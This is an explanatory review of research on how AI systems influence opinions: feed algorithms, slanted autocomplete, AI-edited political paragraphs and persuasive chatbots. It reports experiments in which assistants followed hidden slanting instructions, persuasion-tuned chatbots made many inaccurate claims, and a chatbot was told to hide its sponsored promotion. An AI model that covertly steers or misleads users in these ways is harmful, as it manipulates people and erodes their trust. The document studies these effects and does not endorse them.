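Gauthier and colleagues think switching the algorithm on and switching it off had different effects because of whom people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those accounts. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so switching the algorithm off does not undo its earlier influence. If Facebook and Instagram work the same way, the Meta experiment may have come too late to detect an effect that had built up over years.

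The difference may also reflect who was using the chronological feed beforehand. Only 24% of participants were, and they had to choose it, because the algorithmic feed is the default. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in personality and react differently to new content.

The size and type of the change explain the pattern better than the length of exposure, since the longest experiment found no effect and the shortest found one. Piccardi and colleagues removed nine-tenths of one type of post from view. Switching a whole algorithm on or off changes many things at once, and some of those changes may cancel each other out. On X, for example, the algorithm showed more posts by political activists on both sides and 58% fewer posts by news organisations.

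The results also depend on which outcome a study measures. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalties and feelings are too rigid to change in a few weeks, whereas opinions on recent events are easier to shift. Yet the reranking experiment changed feelings towards the other party in one week, so these feelings can change when the posts are directly about that party. A general shift towards conservative content may mostly change opinions about the issues in the posts. Testing this would require one experiment that makes both kinds of change and measures both party feelings and opinions on issues after each.

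### Which feeds use language models

LinkedIn and X have both published technical descriptions of how they use this technology, but they use it in different ways.

LinkedIn's feed includes suggested posts from people a member doesn't follow. To find them, the company trained Meta's language model LLaMA 3 to turn members and posts into embeddings, using only text. The system selects 2,000 candidates from a pool of millions, according to LinkedIn's paper *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025). In March 2026, LinkedIn announced on its engineering blog a new ranking system "powered by LLMs and GPUs", Social Media Today reports. The platform has more than 1.3 billion members, according to PPC Land's *LinkedIn rebuilds its feed from scratch with LLMs and GPU-powered ranking* (2026).

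After retrieval, a second model orders the posts. It processes more than a thousand of a member's past interactions as a sequence, according to LinkedIn's description in VentureBeat's *How LinkedIn replaced five feed retrieval systems with one LLM model*. A member's past clicks can therefore strengthen or offset any bias in the retriever toward a style of writing.

X (2026) describes its ranker as a "Grok-based transformer", after xAI's language model. Its architecture comes from Grok-1, but the ranker predicts how a user will respond to a post based on what that user has liked, replied to and shared. Nothing in the description indicates that it judges the wording. Separate software classifies posts by category and looks for spam and rule-breaking.

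The ranker estimates the probability of each possible action, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1, a reply 5 and a report −50, and the model gives a post probabilities of 0.10, 0.02 and 0.001. The score is 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05, or 0.15. A machine-written post could therefore rise by attracting more likes or replies, even if the software had no preference for machine writing.

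X first released this code in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), so the experiments from 2023 and 2024 tested older versions of the feed. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann points out that earlier code openly gave Elon Musk's posts special treatment, whereas a trained model now selects posts. The code does not show which kinds of posts such a model has learned to rank higher.

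LinkedIn's retriever is the more obvious place to look for source bias, because it selects posts by their text. Source bias in research retrievers varies widely with their training, so LinkedIn's could favor either human or AI writing. Nobody appears to have published a test of it.

The experiments on opinion don't show what happens when a ranking favours AI writing over human writing. The web pages in Kadoodle dated from before chatbots, so each ranking put some human writers above others. Piccardi and colleagues sorted posts by hostility, and Gauthier and colleagues sorted them by political leaning and type of account. Posts by news organisations lost visibility on X to posts by activists and entertainers, who may well have written their own.

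Researchers could use a browser extension to test whether a feed favours AI-generated posts and whether those posts change opinions. They would run a detector over the posts each user sees, compare the share of AI-generated text in the algorithmic and chronological feeds, and then move the AI-generated posts down for a random half of users. Detectors are less reliable on very short texts, so LinkedIn, where posts are longer, would be a better place to start than X.

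## Writing assistants that alter opinions and how they come across

Writing assistants affect people as they put an opinion into words, whereas search results and feeds affect them as they read. An assistant's suggestions may change what the writer thinks. The finished text may also mislead readers about the writer's opinion, even if that opinion hasn't changed. Researchers have mostly tested the first effect with autocomplete, which suggests the next words as someone types, and the second with chatbots that write a whole paragraph.

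### The first experiment with slanted suggestions

Most research on writers' own opinions builds on *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), an experiment in which 1,506 US adults replied to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others used an editor that suggested text in grey whenever they paused, which they could accept word by word with the tab key. GPT-3 wrote the suggestions, with a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good for society or, for half of these participants, why it is bad. The software repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, because the model otherwise tended to go along with whatever the writer had already argued.

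In the control group, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good for society. People with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely to argue this, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, says people were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. But the 2.04 figure comes from a logistic regression, which normally gives an odds ratio. Doubling the odds would raise the share of favourable sentences from 28% to about 44%, a large increase but well short of double.

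In a survey afterwards, 35% of the control group said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. Opinions shifted in both directions, each time by about a fifth of the usual spread in people's answers.

The assistant had the most influence on the text of people who wrote quickly, possibly because paid participants accept suggestions just to finish sooner. But people who spent four to six minutes on five sentences still wrote posts that leaned towards the assistant's side, about half as much. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

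The experiment had two weaknesses. The control group saw no arguments from the AI, so reading the arguments alone might have changed people's minds. Jakesch and colleagues also asked people about their earlier opinions only after the task, and the assistant seems to have shifted those recollections slightly too.

### Autocomplete compared with a list of arguments

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues addressed both weaknesses in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026), which reports two experiments with 2,582 participants. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results later.

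In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Another group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without the tool. A control group saw neither the suggestions nor the list. The survey afterwards included questions on unrelated topics to disguise its purpose.

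On a five-point scale, people who used the autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the control group. An average shift of that size could come from half of them moving one step, or from one in eight moving from one end of the scale to the other. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, which suggests that writing with the suggestions influences people more than reading the arguments alone. However, people saw the list before they began writing, while the suggestions kept appearing as they wrote, so the arguments may have been fresher in the autocomplete users' minds when they took the survey.

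About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, yet their opinions were also closer to the AI's than the control group's were. This group selected itself, so it may differ from the control group in other ways. In the 2023 experiment, people accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with the assistant. If that was also true here, those who refused every suggestion probably started further from the AI's position than average, so the comparison understates how far they moved.

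In the second experiment, the researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions some weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 made suggestions with a liberal or conservative slant, depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, someone typed "In my view" and the AI continued with an argument that the death penalty violates the US constitution. People who saw such suggestions moved towards the AI's position, while the control group did not. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports the same pattern across all four topics.

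### How suggestions redirect a writer's thinking

In standard theories of writing, people begin by searching their memories for something to say. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) argue that autocomplete interrupts this search and gives writers the easier job of deciding whether they agree with a ready-made sentence. They call the result "reactive writing".

The researchers had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then interviewed them while replaying the session on screen. Typically, a writer paused to think and a suggestion appeared within a second or two. One participant said, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Participants often kept a suggestion if it was well written and they didn't disagree with it. They then reworded it or added an example from their own lives, but usually left the main idea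 unchanged. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong".

Participants felt in control because they could reject or change any sentence, but they couldn't control which ideas the assistant offered. An assistant can therefore influence an essay by choosing its topics, even if the writer agrees with every sentence.

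Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. Among people with the critical assistant, addiction and distraction accounted for 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of the finished text. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds of writing about it by 3.97, and the odds of covering it in words people had typed themselves by 1.65.

Those two ratios probably overstate the AI's influence. The model continued whatever the writer had typed, so someone writing about bullying would get more suggestions about bullying. The researchers acknowledge that the analysis is "not strictly causal". The comparison between the two assistants is stronger evidence, because the original experiment assigned the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one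 wrote more about global connections.

The time people spent writing also fits this explanation. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, so reading and judging the suggestions seems to have taken up most of the time they saved on typing.

Reactive writing could change opinions because people supply their own examples for a claim the AI has chosen, and people are easily persuaded by arguments they have worked out themselves. Williams-Ceci mentions other possible explanations in the interview with Dolan. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find the AI's arguments easier to recall. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

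Reactive writing explains why people write about the AI's topics better than it explains why people who accepted none of its suggestions moved towards its position. One interviewee disliked the assistant's praise of social media and wrote a rebuttal. The AI had still chosen the topic, but arguing against a claim should strengthen the opposite view.

### What writers notice and whether warnings help

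In the 2023 experiment, independent raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the AI suggested supported its assigned side. Few participants noticed this, as only 10% of those who probably agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who probably disagreed said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. In the 2026 experiments, about three-quarters of people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News.

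Only a minority of participants thought the assistant had influenced them. In the 2023 study, about 34% of those who agreed with the assistant said it had inspired or changed their thinking and argument, compared with about 20% of those who disagreed. The rest may have been right, since the favourable assistant raised the share who called social media good by only ten percentage points. Most participants in the 2026 experiments also denied any influence.

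In the second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, warning some people about the assistant's bias before the task did not reduce the shift in their opinions, and neither did telling others about it immediately afterwards. The researchers had expected warnings to help, as they have in research on misinformation.

The reports differ on what the warnings said. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had warned people the AI was biased, while Science News compares the warning to ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes. The difference matters because a general notice gives a writer little to look out for. Even a warning about bias may not help someone who sees nothing wrong with the sentence on the screen.

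More specific information can change how people use a tool. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 149 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as their favourite food or holiday. Some first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values on social issues, trust, security and religion, based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 survey questions. Seeing the chart cut the AI's share of the final essay by an average of 20%. But the study didn't measure people's opinions, and in the autocomplete experiments opinions shifted even among people who used none of the AI's text.

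Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings have to appear alongside the suggestions. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a tool that could do something similar by showing writers, as they type, how closely their text resembles the AI's. People in a small follow-up study used the display to decide when to paraphrase and how much AI influence they wanted. But paraphrasing a suggestion would lower the similarity score even if the writer kept its idea, as the reactive writers often did.

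Bhat and colleagues suggest changing the tool instead. It could complete a sentence only when the writer's direction is clear, and put new ideas in a sidebar. Naaman's simpler solution is to write down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help.

### Weaker slants and longer periods

The researchers gave the assistants in these experiments a strong slant to find out what such a tool could do, so the results don't show that the autocomplete in ordinary email software shifts opinions by half a point. But a company or government could build a slanted assistant just as easily, since the 2023 version needed only a few words of hidden instruction.

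A model may influence people's opinions even if no one deliberately slanted it. In a chatbot experiment in *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), the supposedly neutral model moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on some topics. An ordinary writing assistant also has to suggest some arguments before others, and millions of people may get similar suggestions.

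Short suggestions probably have less influence. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2024) had 414 people write stories, some with single-word suggestions like those on a phone keyboard. Some suggestions fitted gender stereotypes and others went against them, for example by making a doctor a woman. Suggestions that went against stereotypes sometimes changed the stories, but writers overrode them much more often than the stereotypical ones. Even when every suggestion went against the stereotype, stereotypical stories remained more common. Deeply held assumptions may also be harder to shift than opinions about standardised tests.

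Nobody knows how long the effects of autocomplete last. Both teams surveyed people soon after the task. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo study of chatbots, found that most shifts in opinion were still present after a week. Writing tools could have a weaker effect than a chatbot that argues its case, or a stronger one because people use them every day. Testing this would require a follow-up survey weeks later, and ideally a group that used the slanted tool repeatedly.

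Without that evidence, any effect on elections is hard to predict. Naaman told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to change a result. But the experiments measured opinions on single policies, and a voter who becomes half a point less keen on fracking may still vote for the same party.

### How readers see people who write with AI

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied what readers infer about a writer. Across three experiments, 2,939 people in the UK wrote about political issues and 11,091 others judged what they wrote.

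In the main experiment, 1,501 writers each considered three proposals, such as compulsory Covid vaccination. For each proposal, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the list or the full text. The writers edited the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then said which paragraph they would rather use to explain their view.

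Participants edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most edits were minor. They preferred the AI's version in 63% of cases and their own in about 16%, with no preference in the rest. Since they had already written their own paragraph, they weren't choosing the AI's to save effort. About half of those who preferred the AI's version said it expressed their opinion better.

A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs on 29 attributes of the text or its writer, without being told that AI was involved. The main comparison included the writers' edits and left out cases where writers had preferred their own paragraph. The AI changed readers' impressions on all 29 attributes. The table shows four of the changes and how acceptable writers said each would be.

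| With AI, the text or writer seemed | Change in rating, in points out of 100 | Acceptability to writers, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More politically extreme | +4.5 | 35.0 |

With AI, writers also seemed more confident (+7.8), more optimistic (+9.6) and slightly less angry. Readers took them to be richer and better educated. The odds of a higher education rating were 5.3 times as high with AI. If half of the writers seemed to have a degree based on their own paragraphs, about 84% would seem to have one based on the AI versions.

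Röttger and colleagues call these changes distortions. They compared readers' judgements of writers with what the writers said about themselves, and found that AI made the judgements less accurate. The comparison was needed because a difference from someone's unaided writing isn't necessarily an error. A person who writes badly may seem less sure or less informed than they are, and AI could correct that impression.

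The changes were largest when the AI had only a rating to work from, averaging 10.5 points across 20 attributes, each rated out of 100. They still averaged 6.0 points when the writer supplied a full paragraph and asked the AI to "improve" it. Even a light edit can change the opinion a text expresses. In an example from Abdulhai and colleagues, a student had concluded that "perhaps" America was not ready for self-driving cars. They asked Claude Haiku only to correct the grammar, but it removed the "perhaps" and added a condition about using the cars efficiently.

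Another of their results seems to contradict the finding that AI makes people look more extreme. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and found that essays by heavy AI users were nearly 70% more likely to stay neutral. The heavy users chose to rely on AI, so they may have cared less about the question to begin with. The tasks also differed. The AI in Röttger and colleagues' experiment had to express a position the writer gave it, while someone who asks a chatbot an open question may well get a balanced answer and use it.

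AI also made writers seem more alike, with readers' ratings varying less on 22 of the 29 attributes. The standard deviation of confidence ratings fell from 24.1 to 20.5 points. People who had seemed unsure changed most. A writer at the 10th percentile for confidence gained 18.3 points, while one at the 90th gained 2.6. Part of that difference may be chance. Only about ten readers rated each paragraph, so some paragraphs will have scored low partly through bad luck, and any second paragraph by the same writer would tend to score closer to the average.

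### Effects on trust and persuasion

In June 2026, the researchers tested whether these impressions affect what readers do. They gave each of 802 readers 20p and asked how much they would give to a paragraph's author. The author would supposedly receive three times that amount and could return some of it. Readers gave 1.56p more when AI had helped with the paragraph. In another test, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposal before and after reading a paragraph about it. On a 100-point scale, the AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's position than the human ones did.

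The AI's advantages in trust and persuasion were larger where it had changed readers' impressions more in the main experiment. Where it had changed them most, the advantage was 2.49 points in trust and 2.87 points in persuasion. Where it had changed them least, the advantage was 0.58 points in trust, with no detectable difference in persuasion.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that the effects come specifically from AI that distorts. However, they chose pairs of paragraphs whose ratings differed a lot or a little, rather than assigning large and small distortions at random. AI tends to change impressions most when the original is weak, so the highly distorted pairs may be the ones that compared a poor paragraph with a competent one. Readers might have trusted a good human editor's version just as much.

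### Why the distortions are hard to remove

Writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme but accepted text that had this effect. To find out whether they were unaware of the effect, the researchers showed disclaimers to most of a new group of 669 writers. Some read that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, some read that it tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, and some read both. Writers who were shown a disclaimer had to acknowledge it before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between the two versions.

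None of the disclaimers reliably changed how often people edited the AI text or preferred it to their own. With only about 150 to 185 writers in each group, the test could have missed a change of a few percentage points. The result also doesn't show that writers knowingly accepted the distortion. They may have believed that AI tends to exaggerate without noticing it in the paragraph they were reading.

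The researchers then tried to change the AI's output in an experiment with another 769 writers. When the AI wrote from a list of reasons without any correction, writers seemed 7.4 points more extreme than in their own paragraphs. When the AI was also instructed to preserve the writer's position, the gap was 6.2 points, but the 1.2-point drop could be due to chance.

A method called reranking worked better. The AI wrote ten versions of each paragraph. One model, which the researchers had trained on the earlier ratings, predicted what position readers would see in each version. Another used the writer's list of reasons to predict what position readers would have seen in the writer's own paragraph. For each version, the software calculated

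δ = |predicted rating of the AI version − 50| − |predicted rating of the writer's own version − 50|

where 50 is the neutral point, so a positive δ means that the AI version seems more extreme. It multiplied the size of δ by 0.688 if the version was more extreme and by 0.448 if it was more moderate, because more writers objected to seeming extreme, and chose the version with the lowest result.

Suppose readers would rate the writer's own paragraph at 70, 20 points from neutral. An AI version rated 74 has a δ of 4 and a penalty of about 2.8. A second version, rated 65, has a δ of −5 and a penalty of about 2.2, so the software chooses the second version even though it is slightly further from the writer's position.

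Reranking cut the exaggeration from 7.4 to 3.4 points. But writers then preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. The paragraphs also lost about a quarter of the AI's usual boost to confidence and clarity, and a sixth of its boost to how knowledgeable the writer seemed. Readers tend to see people with stronger positions as clearer and more confident, so it is hard to reduce one impression without reducing the others. Röttger and colleagues point out that this gives AI companies little incentive to fix the problem, because people would like a more faithful assistant less.

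## Persuasion by chatbots and whether people notice it

A chatbot can argue with people openly, answer their objections and keep giving reasons for as long as they reply, whereas a writing assistant influences them through sentences they might have written themselves. In experiments, one conversation of about ten minutes often changes opinions more than political advertising does. But most participants were paid to discuss a topic the researchers had chosen, and the effect was much smaller in a large test of ordinary use in 2026.

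### How a persuasion experiment works

Participants first rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The software then randomly assigns them to a chatbot that argues for the statement or, in the control group, to one that chats about something neutral. Both groups then rate the statement again. Suppose both start at an average of 40, and the persuasion group ends at 52 and the control group at 42. The effect is 10 points rather than 12, because the control group rose 2 points without any persuasion. If the researchers ask again a month later and the gap is 4 points, 40% of the effect has lasted.

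Points on such a scale do not convert directly into votes. A 10-point shift changes someone's side if it takes them from 45 to 55, but not if it takes them from 10 to 20. In experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved supporters of the opposing candidate by about 10 points. David Rand of Cornell University, one of the researchers, says in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that roughly one in ten respondents in these experiments switched their stated vote. By comparison, Vargiu and Nai (2025) estimate in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. However, people in the chatbot experiments gave their new voting intentions right after the chat, not on polling day.

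### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with adults in the UK. The preprint gives 76,977 participants, but a summary of the version later published in *Science* gives 42,357, so the larger figure probably counts some people more than once. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average.

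The researchers varied the models and their instructions to separate several possible causes.

| Change to the chatbot | Effect without it, in points | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Training to persuade, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Training to persuade, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
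| Information about the user | 8.5 | 0.4 |

To produce the training gains in the table, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, predicted which draft would change the person's mind most, and the software sent that one. Hackenburg and colleagues say in their summary that training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. That figure appears to come from a small Llama model, whose effect rose from about 6 to 9 points. For commercial models the average gain was only about 6%. After training, the small model was about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, and it can run on a laptop, where no company can restrict its use.

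Ordinary updates can affect a chatbot's persuasiveness more than model size does. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the researchers believe the two were the same size. A chatbot may therefore become more persuasive from one month to the next without any announcement to its users.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to the user helped much less than many people had feared. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear benefit from tailoring, and found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In Hackenburg and colleagues' larger study, however, a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 shifted opinions by 6.9 points, while a conversation with the same model shifted them by about 10.5.

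Chatbots were less persuasive when instructed to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values than when instructed to supply facts. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The average correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, but this estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 0.05 to 0.99.

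### More claims and more errors

Telling models to use facts also made some of them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims using a language model with web search, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of all claims as accurate. The March version of GPT-4o fell from 78% accuracy under other instructions to 62% when told to use facts. GPT-4.5 fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

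The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions shifted opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. It made about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average chatbot made 5.6, 16% of them inaccurate. A person who talked to the most persuasive version would therefore have read six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one from the average chatbot.

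The false claims do not seem to make chatbots more persuasive. Conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The researchers also told a large Llama model to invent evidence, which did not make it more persuasive, but this test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Rand suspects that a model pushed for more and more facts eventually runs out of accurate ones and makes some up, according to Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026).

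### Experiments with voters in three countries

Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters in real campaigns and published their results in *Nature* in December 2025. In the United States, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. When it argued about policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. Waldron says the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by 1.5 points, but Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, puts the figure at 2.3 in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. Rand told Scientific American that the shift was "not a huge effect", though larger than one would expect from campaign adverts.

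The effects were about three times as large in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118) as in the United States, possibly because Americans had firmer opinions of the two candidates. That would fit the search-ranking experiments, in which the order of results had less influence on Indian voters who already knew the candidates well.

Barring the chatbot from using facts and data cut its persuasive effect by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. This is stronger evidence that facts matter than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the instruction themselves. But a chatbot without facts may also sound evasive, which could explain some of the drop. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers told every chatbot to be accurate.

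Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). These experiments therefore cannot show what happens when people do not know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them.

### Chatbots against skilled human persuaders

Early chatbots were about as persuasive as people. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises Huang and Wang's review of 121 experiments, in which AI and human communicators changed attitudes and behaviour about equally. Newer models do better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 competed with several kinds of human persuader on ten UK policy issues. The people they tried to persuade were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

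| Persuader | Shift compared with a neutral chat, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and read what it would have written in their place. No human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

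The AI wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. They think its advantage lies in the number of claims it can make, which fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12 under these limits.

The researchers' figures suggest that the number of claims is not the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, so they must have made only about four or five per conversation. Yet they were as persuasive as an AI that made 12. Each claim may be more persuasive when a person makes it, perhaps because people choose the one that answers the listener's objection. The limits on the AI also slowed it down and shortened its replies, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the number of claims.

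The AI was also better at persuading people to donate money. Another 2,888 people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6p on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3p. People might respond differently if the sum were large or the canvasser stood at their door.

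### How long the effects last

In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained in the experiments with voters. Most of the effect fades over a longer period. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be due to chance. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

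A conversation in spring would therefore have little influence on an autumn election, but one in the final week might influence it. Repeated conversations could keep an opinion from returning to what it was, though Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this.

### Correcting false beliefs

The same abilities can make people better informed. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that conversations with a chatbot durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review of nine such trials, which found an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations (a measure of the usual spread in people's answers). This is larger than many of the political effects. Waldron reports that the reduction also occurs when people believe they are talking to a human expert, so it does not depend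 on special trust in machines.

Luettgau and colleagues (2026), cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that conversational AI increased people's political knowledge as effectively as their own internet searches did.

Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. Whether a conversation leaves someone better informed therefore depends on what the chatbot has been told to argue and how accurate its claims are. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation, with a correlation of 0.05. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

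### Warning people that the chatbot is biased

Warnings are an obvious remedy. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested one in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a preregistered experiment with 2,144 Americans run between 17 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. Each participant held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. GPT-4.1, instructed to remain truthful, then tried to change each participant's mind over three rounds.

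Before the conversation, a quarter of participants saw no message, and another quarter read a general notice that AI systems may be biased. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. The fourth group read a similar warning, plus information about political donations and statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a photograph of him beside a politician from that party. The information was true, but the researchers selected it according to the reader's party, so Democrats learned of Altman's donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and Republicans of his donation to Joe Biden's campaign.

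Without a message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the lighter partisan warning (23% less) and by 0.86 after the heavier one (28% less). Both warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the general notice, which resembles those that chatbots usually carry. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34.4% reversed their view without a message and 22.1% did so after the heavier warning.

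These percentages may understate the warnings' effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison chose participants because they held a mistaken belief, and people chosen for a high rating tend to give a slightly lower one the next time, even if nothing happens in between. Every group with these beliefs had a conversation, so nobody knows how much of the 1.20 points came from the chatbot. If, for example, 0.30 points would have occurred anyway, the heavier warning removed 0.34 of the remaining 0.90, or 38%.

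In the transcripts, people who had seen the heavier warning wrote more and argued more instead of simply dismissing the chatbot, which may be how the warnings worked. Warnings about a slanted autocomplete tool had no such effect, possibly because a suggestion in the middle of their own sentence does not feel to people like an opponent's argument.

The chatbot in this experiment was correcting errors, so people who resisted it kept more of their mistaken beliefs. A partisan warning makes readers suspicious of the source without helping them tell which claims are wrong. Politicians who want voters to ignore an accurate correction could use the same warning.

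### Labels for adverts and for AI

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* compares hidden and open promotion. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book they would receive, using either a search page or a chatbot. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

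| How the service promoted the books | Chose a sponsored book | Score for detecting the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Same, told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if they noticed no promotion. These scores are then averaged. When the chatbot was told to persuade but used no labels, only 22.3% of people reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it favoured. The score is harder to interpret for people who saw labels, because someone who has been openly warned about the promotion may not regard it as bias and so may not report it.

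The labels and warning together lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They may still have helped, because the published standard errors are consistent with a reduction as large as about 12 points. If the chatbot's effect is measured as the share choosing a sponsored book above the 20% expected by chance, a 12-point reduction would remove roughly 30% of it, about the same proportion as the heavier partisan warning removed.

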